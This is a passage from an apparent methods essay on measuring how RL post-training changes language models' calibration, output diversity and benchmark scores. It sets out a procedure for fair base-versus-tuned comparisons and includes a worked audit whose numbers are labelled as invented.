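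The best-known evidence of damage from RL tuning is a pair of plots in the GPT-4 report. On part of MMLU, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 assigned to its chosen answer with how often that answer was correct. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.007, but the error rose to 0.074 after RLHF.

RL could make a model's probabilities less calibrated because always choosing the most likely answer earns the most reward. Suppose that, given the evidence available to a model, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. If the model chooses in those proportions, it is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always chooses A, it is right 70% of the time. RL therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 70% of the time. The model's token probabilities then reflect which action earns the most reward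 instead of the strength of the evidence.

An RL-tuned model may still contain information about its uncertainty even when it is badly calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports that an RLHF model from Anthropic looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 fixed most of the problem. That temperature turns probabilities of 97% and 3% into 80% and 20%, without changing which answer the model prefers. If one temperature repairs calibration across many questions, RL must have exaggerated the model's confidence in a fairly uniform way. A comparison at temperature 1 can't distinguish this from a real loss of information. Researchers can tell them apart by choosing a temperature for each model on one set of questions and measuring calibration on another.

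### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) tested this on RLHF models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often cutting the ECE by about half.

The choice between the two measures can reverse a comparison between a base model and a tuned one. Suppose both are right 70% of the time and show the same confidence on every question:

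| | Token probability | ECE | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.25 |
| Tuned model | 98% | 0.28 | 75% | 0.05 |

The base model looks much better calibrated when measured by token probability and much worse when measured by stated confidence. Pretraining rewards accurate token probabilities, since the model learns to predict text. But when a base model completes the phrase "I am this confident:", it predicts a number that some writer might have put there, which may be unrelated to the model's own accuracy. RL can reward the tuned model for distorting its token probabilities, while instruction training may teach it to treat a question about confidence as a question about its own answer.

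Reasoning also makes a model's confidence harder to measure. If a model has just written "so the answer must be B", it will give the letter B a probability of nearly 100%, however shaky the reasoning was. The uncertainty is in whether it would reach B again on another try. The share of repeated outputs that reach the same answer is therefore a better measure for such models, though it takes more computation.

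### Calibration after RLVR

Tu and colleagues report a factual question test for models trained to reason. They counted the questions for which they could extract no answer, and calculated accuracy and ECE only on questions that all the compared models of a given size had answered:

| Model | No answer | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| 14B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
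| 14B with RL | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| 32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| 32B with RL | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

These figures don't support a general claim that RLVR damages calibration. The distilled models, which were trained without RL, had the highest ECE at both Qwen sizes. The RL models were slightly better calibrated than the distilled ones, and DeepSeek-R1 was much better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. None of the models in the table is a pure base model, so we can't tell from this test how far calibration has moved since pretraining.

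A change in ECE can come from a change in accuracy as well as in confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence was about 77% for DeepSeek-V3 and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, and of the 0.18 drop in ECE from V3 to R1, about 0.07 came from more correct answers and 0.11 from lower confidence. It is unclear exactly what "confidence" means here, because Tu and colleagues describe the ECE in this test as based on stated confidence but elsewhere give token probabilities as the default.

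The number of questions the models answered changed much more, and an ordinary accuracy score can make this look like an improvement. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. After RL, it answers all 1,000, getting the same 300 right plus 100 of the other 500. Its score rises from 30% to 40%, but its wrong answers rise from 200 to 600. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, its total falls from 100 to −200. Tu and colleagues recommend also comparing accuracy on the questions that both models answered, which in this example is 60% both before and after RL.

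Their counts of declined answers may still exaggerate the loss of caution, because they include every output without an extractable answer, even when the model answered in an unexpected form. In the Qwen families, almost all of the change had already appeared in the distilled models, so it can't be attributed to RL.

Evidence on instruction following is similarly mixed. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning training made models worse at following instructions, especially in long outputs. They also cite one in which RLVR made models better at following precise instructions they weren't trained on. The effect probably depends on whether training rewarded following instructions.

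### Less varied outputs

For many requests, such as ideas for a birthday party, a user wants several different answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF models produced less varied outputs than SFT models, although they coped better with unfamiliar inputs. Because the comparison was with SFT models instead of a base model, the result is fairly direct evidence about the RL stage. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites it as a reason to reward novelty during training.

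West and Potts (2025) made a broader comparison in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base models, Meta's Instruct versions, and the Tülu 3 models after each stage of training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favored 7. The base models slightly favored 7 too, but their choices were far more even.

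The result was less clear when the models had to generate ten numbers at once. At 70B, all three Tülu models produced a more even mix of numbers than the base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats, which a random process wouldn't do. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers are all different only about 0.15% of the time, yet the tuned models produced sequences with no repeats more often than any other kind. A test that only counted how often each number appeared would have ranked the tuned models above the base model.

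West and Potts also had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent knew the probability of each of the model's moves and chose the best reply to the likeliest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfectly random player would break even. In a game of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, it would escape six times in seven, for a net score of 71.4. The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

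| Game and model size | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Hide-and-seek, 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| Hide-and-seek, 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |

The base models were best in every row, but RL caused little of the decline. In hide-and-seek, SFT and DPO together lowered the score by more than 80 points at each size, and the RL stage lowered it by another 3 to 5. Meta's Instruct models also did badly, and according to West and Potts, their training used SFT, DPO and selected samples. The games show that post-training makes these models more predictable, but provide little evidence about RL in particular.

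West and Potts ran small poetry contests on four topics, each with five poems from the 70B base model and five from each of two tuned models. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics, which would happen about 1% of the time if each model had an equal chance. No base-model poem won for pleasantness, and the base model's poems had the lowest typical rank for preference. Part of the originality may be oddness, since one winning poem about coffee was mostly about brain chemistry. Picking only the winner also favours a model whose poems vary widely, even if most of them are poor.

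### Equal temperatures and unequal randomness

The same temperature produces different amounts of randomness in different models, so testing both at temperature 1 is not necessarily a fair comparison. Suppose a base model splits its probability 70% to 30% between two good ways to begin a story, and the tuned model splits it 95% to 5%. The tuned model's temperature would have to be about 3.5 to bring its split back to 70% and 30%.

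That temperature would also apply to every other token. If the tuned model gives 99% to the correct spelling of a word and 1% to a mistake, a temperature of 3.5 would raise the chance of a mistake to about 21%. Matching the models' average randomness can therefore restore variety to a story's plot but also add many spelling mistakes. West and Potts report that the preference for certain numbers persisted after they used temperature to account for the difference in randomness. Spelling and grammar weren't a concern in that test because each answer was a single number.

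For longer outputs, researchers should test each model at several temperatures and plot quality against variety. Suppose that at temperature 1, ten stories from the base model contain eight different plots and score 5 out of 10 for quality, while ten from the tuned model contain three plots and score 8. This difference may only reflect the choice of temperature. If the tuned model can produce eight plots at a higher temperature and still score 6, it is better than the base model at the same level of variety. If its score falls to 2, tuning has made it worse at producing varied stories. Shenfeld and colleagues compare RL and SFT in the same way, but vary the training settings instead of the temperature.

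The measure of variety also needs care, because counting different words will make a base model's outputs look varied if they go off topic or are nonsense. Scoring quality separately exposes this problem, provided that the judge doesn't just give higher scores to the smooth style of tuned models.

### When tuned models match a population better

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models from five families on 94 tasks about the US population, such as estimating what share of people of a given age and sex have diabetes. In every family, the tuned model matched or beat the base model overall, although tuning lowered some scores on individual tasks. We might expect lower overall scores if tuning concentrates probability on fewer answers, because that could make models worse at representing how people differ.

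The scoring method may explain part of this. On a yes-or-no question, a model scores 100 if its answer is statistically indistinguishable from the survey data, and zero if it is no closer to the data than the better of two simple guesses (an even split or 100% on one answer). Suppose 10% of a group has diabetes. A base model that gives "yes" a 40% probability scores zero, because a guess of 0% is closer. A tuned model that gives "yes" 5% scores about 50. Concentrating probability on the likelier answer helps when the true share is close to 0% or 100%, but would hurt when people are evenly divided.

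A model can also describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. For example, it can say that a fair coin lands heads half the time and still answer "heads" whenever someone asks it to toss one. West and Potts tested sampling, while Plečko and colleagues mostly tested whether models could describe distributions, so both results can be right.

The counterexample is modest because none of the models did well. In a related test of larger models, a program that gave the national average for every group would have scored 46 out of 100, higher than any model's score. Scores also can't fall below zero, so if a base model scores zero on a task, the benchmark can't show whether tuning moved its answers further from the survey data. Comparing the distances from the survey data before scores are cut off at zero would show how often this happened.

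## How should a fair comparison be run and reported?

A comparison can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one may leave the others in place. A researcher who finds a better prompt for the base model but keeps an answer extractor that reads only boxed answers may still report a gain that comes mostly from formatting. Some choices are also trustworthy only if the researcher made them before seeing the results.

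### The procedure

1. State the claim and the result that would count against it. "RL improved the model" is too vague to test. "RL raised accuracy on competition mathematics by at least 5 points when each model has its best prompt" determines the settings and roughly how many questions the test needs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes agreeing on the approach before collecting data as best practice.

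2. Find the exact checkpoint that RL started from. Lyu looked for models whose developers had applied RLVR directly to a named public base model, with no SFT or distillation in between. Of 22 candidate pairs, only ten qualified.

3. Choose the prompt, temperature and length limit on questions that are not in the final test, with equal effort for both models. The International Network suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70% to 80% of the benchmark and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. On MATH-500, this would leave 100 to 150 questions and roughly double the standard error. On AIME, it would leave six to nine. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a researcher can avoid the problem by tuning on a benchmark's separate training set, if it has one.

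4. Run both models in one harness on the same hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two models on AIME 2024 in two harnesses, keeping the hardware and decoding settings fixed. One model scored 26.6% in both, while the other scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Chance could explain that difference, since they averaged only three runs, but a baseline copied from another harness would carry the same uncertainty. Before the full run, a few questions can reveal a broken setup. A model with a true accuracy of 64% has only a 0.6% chance of missing all five of five questions. Five questions can't distinguish 49% from 64%, however, so a smaller error needs a larger trial.

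5. Store every output, along with the full prompt, the model version, the decoding settings and the exact version of the code. Lyu also stored a hash of the question file with each set of outputs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file, so matching hashes show that both models received the same questions.

6. Score the stored outputs with two different extractors, and read a sample of those on which they disagree. Across 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, Lyu found a median difference of 15 points between the largest and smallest gains that public extractors reported on the same text. Researchers should also report how often the extractor finds an answer in the base model's outputs, which they can measure before any RL takes place.

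7. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the models, question by question. A statistical model can extract more from the same data. In a report for NIST, the US standards institute, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate the difficulty of each question and divide the variation in scores among its sources. They illustrate the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks, and report that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

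8. Repeat the test on new questions and check the old ones for contamination. Tu and colleagues used the question-completion test described earlier, showing models the first 80% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer on 58.0% of MATH-500 questions but on none from AIME 2025. A capable model might guess the end of an easy question and then solve it, so reproducing the missing words exactly is stronger evidence of memorization than giving the right answer. Tu and colleagues also want researchers to search the training data for similar text where they can, a check they left out of their own audit.

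The same steps work for comparing behavior, with some changes. Step 3 becomes a test of both models with both prompts, because there is no single "best" prompt for sycophancy. In step 6, the second score can come from a different judge or from people. Step 8 needs new topics as well as new wording.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model?

Published guidelines mostly recommend compatible things, but they conflict on whether the two models should have the same settings:

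| Guidance | Prompts and decoding | Scoring | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Temperature and top-p tuned for each model, then fixed across tests | An extractor that recognizes equivalent answers | At least ten seeds on small tests |
| Tu and colleagues | The same decoding settings and number of tries | A program where possible, otherwise a judge tested with several prompts | At least three seeds |
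| Lyu | No rule | A named extractor, its success rate on the base model, and a second extractor | No rule |
| International Network | Identical or tuned, depending on the goal | Always identical | Several answers per question, as the budget allows |

Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend releasing the code, prompts and outputs, packaging the software so others can run it unchanged, and allowing enough output tokens for long solutions. They cite *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) among earlier calls for statistical rigor, including error bars and repeated runs.

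Tu and colleagues want all models to use identical settings because changing the temperature or the number of tries can give one model extra search. They ask researchers to report the exact number of tries for each model and plot accuracy against that number. Hochlehnert and colleagues tune the settings for each model because a temperature that works well for one may work poorly for another. Researchers can address both concerns by tuning the temperature separately for each model and giving every model the same number of tries.

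The most useful rule, from the International Network, is that scoring must always be the same, but models can generate their outputs in different ways if the goal is to find out what each can do. For a paper on RL, it is best to report both the gain with shared settings and the gain with each model's best settings.

The US government's guide is less settled. NIST announced a first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary. The International Network's guidance, published in July, takes three design principles from that draft: comparability between models, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. These can conflict, because a prompt that both models can use may be one nobody would choose for the base model in practice.

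There is less official guidance on behavioral claims. The Network's document excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would rule out most tests of sycophancy, but its advice on keeping logs and checking automated judges against people applies equally to those tests. Tu and colleagues' standard also covers refusals and calibration.

### A worked audit with invented numbers

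Suppose a team reports that RL raised a model's accuracy on a 500-question mathematics test from 40% to 70%. The team tested both models with the prompt used in RL training and a short output limit, and extracted only boxed answers.

An auditor tries several prompts and length limits for each model on a separate set of problems. The RL-tuned model does best with its original settings, but the base model does better with four solved examples and a longer limit. The auditor rescores both models' outputs with an extractor that also recognizes answers written in sentences, then tests both models on 500 new problems.

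| Corrections so far | Base (%) | RL-tuned (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Better prompt and length limit for the base model | 51 | 70 | 19 |
| The same, with the broader extractor | 58 | 72 | 14 |
| The same, on new questions | 44 | 54 | 10 |

On the new questions, the RL-tuned model solves 80 that the base model misses and misses 30 that the base model solves. The paired formula gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is 10 ± 4 percentage points.

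It would be easy to conclude that poor settings caused 11 points of the original gain, the extractor 5 and contamination 4. But these shares depend on the order of the corrections. If the auditor changes the extractor first, the base model's original outputs score 52% and the RL-tuned model's score 72%, which makes the gain 20 points:

| Gain on the old questions | Box-only extractor | Broader extractor |
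|---|---|---|
| Original settings for the base model | 30 | 20 |
| Better settings for the base model | 19 | 14 |

In this order, the extractor accounts for 10 points and the settings for 6. The two corrections overlap because the solved examples also show the base model how to box its answers, so either change would recover some correct answers that the first extractor missed. Alone, correcting the settings removes 11 points and correcting the extractor removes 10, but together they remove only 16, so 5 points could be assigned to either one. Averaging over the two orders gives 8.5 points for the settings and 7.5 for the extractor, but that is only a convention. Publishing all four gains is better because it lets readers see the overlap.

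The last correction is the least certain. If the 14-point gain on the old questions also has an interval of ± 4, the interval for the drop from 14 to 10 is about ± 5.7 (the square root of 4² + 4²), so chance could explain the whole drop. The new problems were also harder for both models, which can change the gain even without contamination.

The original 30-point difference is still correct for someone who uses both models with that prompt and a program that reads only boxed answers. The estimate of 10 ± 4 is much better evidence for the claim that RL improved the model's mathematics. But it applies to one checkpoint, so it can't show that another run of the same recipe would do as well.

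### Claims and the controls they need

Few papers need every possible control. The wording of the claim determines which ones are essential, and a narrower claim can save a lot of work.

| Claim | Control it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The tuned model works better in this product | The product's prompt, settings and scoring for both models | No improvement on typical requests |
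| RL improved mathematical accuracy | Good settings for each model, one extractor and new questions | An interval that rules out a gain of useful size |
| RL caused the gain, not SFT | The checkpoint from just before RL | That checkpoint scores as well |
| This recipe is worth its cost | A cheaply trained model from the same starting checkpoint | The cheap model matches it |
| RL taught the model to solve new problems | Many equal tries on problems the base model rarely solves | The base model also solves them within the stated number of tries |
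| Training on mathematics helped in other subjects | A second extractor on the same outputs | The gain disappears when it reads both models' answers |
| RL made the model more sycophantic | Both prompts for both models, a count of unusable answers, and the checkpoint from before RL | The earlier checkpoint is equally sycophantic under the same conditions |
| RL removed information about uncertainty | The same confidence measure, with a temperature fitted on other questions | The tuned model's fitted confidence predicts errors as well as the earlier checkpoint's |
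| RL made outputs less varied | Several temperatures, with quality scored separately | The tuned model is equally varied at the same quality |

A result that fails to support a claim doesn't always refute it. If the claim is that RL added 5 points, a confidence interval for the gain from −1 to 1 points would refute it, but an interval from −3 to 9 would mean the test was too small to settle the question.

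A claim that RL solved new problems should include the number of tries the base model had, as in "RL solved problems that the base model missed in 1,000 tries". Li and colleagues similarly treat an answer they didn't find as unobserved under their test conditions, not as impossible for the model.

### Publishing the outputs

If researchers publish every output with a question number, other people can check most of a comparison without running either model. They can try another extractor, calculate paired intervals, find answers that hit the length limit, and check whether a base model failed to solve the questions or just continued them. They can also run analyses the original team didn't consider. Li and colleagues matched results question by question and found a pattern that an average score would have hidden. After RL, the models correctly answered by default 85% to 92% of the questions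 that a base model had solved in more than 35% of its tries but missed by default.

The outputs of an ordinary test are fairly easy to store. If two models each write ten answers of about 5,000 characters to each of 500 questions, they produce about 50 megabytes of text. Storage becomes harder with more models and prompts. Lyu had 264 output files, and 256 of them were together too large to publish with the paper. Lyu published the hashes of all 264, so anyone who gets the files from the author can check that they haven't changed.

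Publishing outputs conflicts with keeping a test private. The International Network notes that private questions or answers reduce the risk of contamination, while published outputs may repeat the questions and reveal the answers. This matters little for a public benchmark such as MATH-500, whose questions and answers are already public. For a private test, researchers could publish only whether each model got each numbered question right, and give the full outputs to an independent auditor. Outsiders could then calculate paired intervals but couldn't check the extractor themselves.

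### What each check costs

Checks that use stored outputs take almost no time or compute. They include rescoring, measuring how often the extractor finds an answer, counting refusals, and calculating paired confidence intervals. Comparing a judge's scores with human scores takes longer, but a sample of the outputs is enough.

Changing the prompt, the temperature or the questions requires new outputs. Testing five prompts at three temperatures on 100 questions takes 1,500 outputs per model with one answer each. A final test with four answers to each of 500 questions takes 2,000. Measuring coverage with 256 tries on the same 500 questions takes 128,000, or 64 times as many, so it makes sense only for claims about what a model can solve at all. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy curves and repeated runs make evaluation take more compute.

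New training usually takes the most compute. Researchers need it to find out whether a second RL run gives the same result, whether fine-tuning with little compute would do as well, or whether the gap remains after both models are trained on the task. The RL runs in the earlier examples took from about 12 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The International Network does not specify which checks evaluators with little money should do first. For a published RL gain, they should start by rescoring the existing outputs. They should then retest the base model with a few better prompts, because this requires new outputs from only one model and often changes the result by more than 10 points. If the paper makes a claim about general ability, they should next test the models on new questions. Repeated RL runs can wait unless the paper claims that its method works reliably or beats another method by a small margin.

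### How many papers do this?

The available counts of how developers test their models come from small samples. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed how the developers of 21 reasoning models had tested them on AIME 2024. Ten of the models were RL-tuned. For six of those ten, the developers drew at least ten answers per question, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, and for the other four, between one and five. Developers tested four of the ten with custom evaluation code and the other six with three different harnesses.

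Reporting of the scoring method looks somewhat better, since only three of the 17 sets of results in Lyu's sample lacked an explanation of it.

Tu and colleagues retested seven tuned models under one set of conditions and compared 14 scores with the published ones, which gives a rough measure of how well published scores can be reproduced. Eight scores differed by more than 4 points, with the published score higher in five and lower in three. The largest gap was for Open-RS3 on AIME 2024, which had a published score of 46.7% but scored 30.9% when retested. Hochlehnert and colleagues independently measured 29.7% for the same model, which makes the lower figure more believable. As with STILL-3, the other gaps don't necessarily indicate mistakes.
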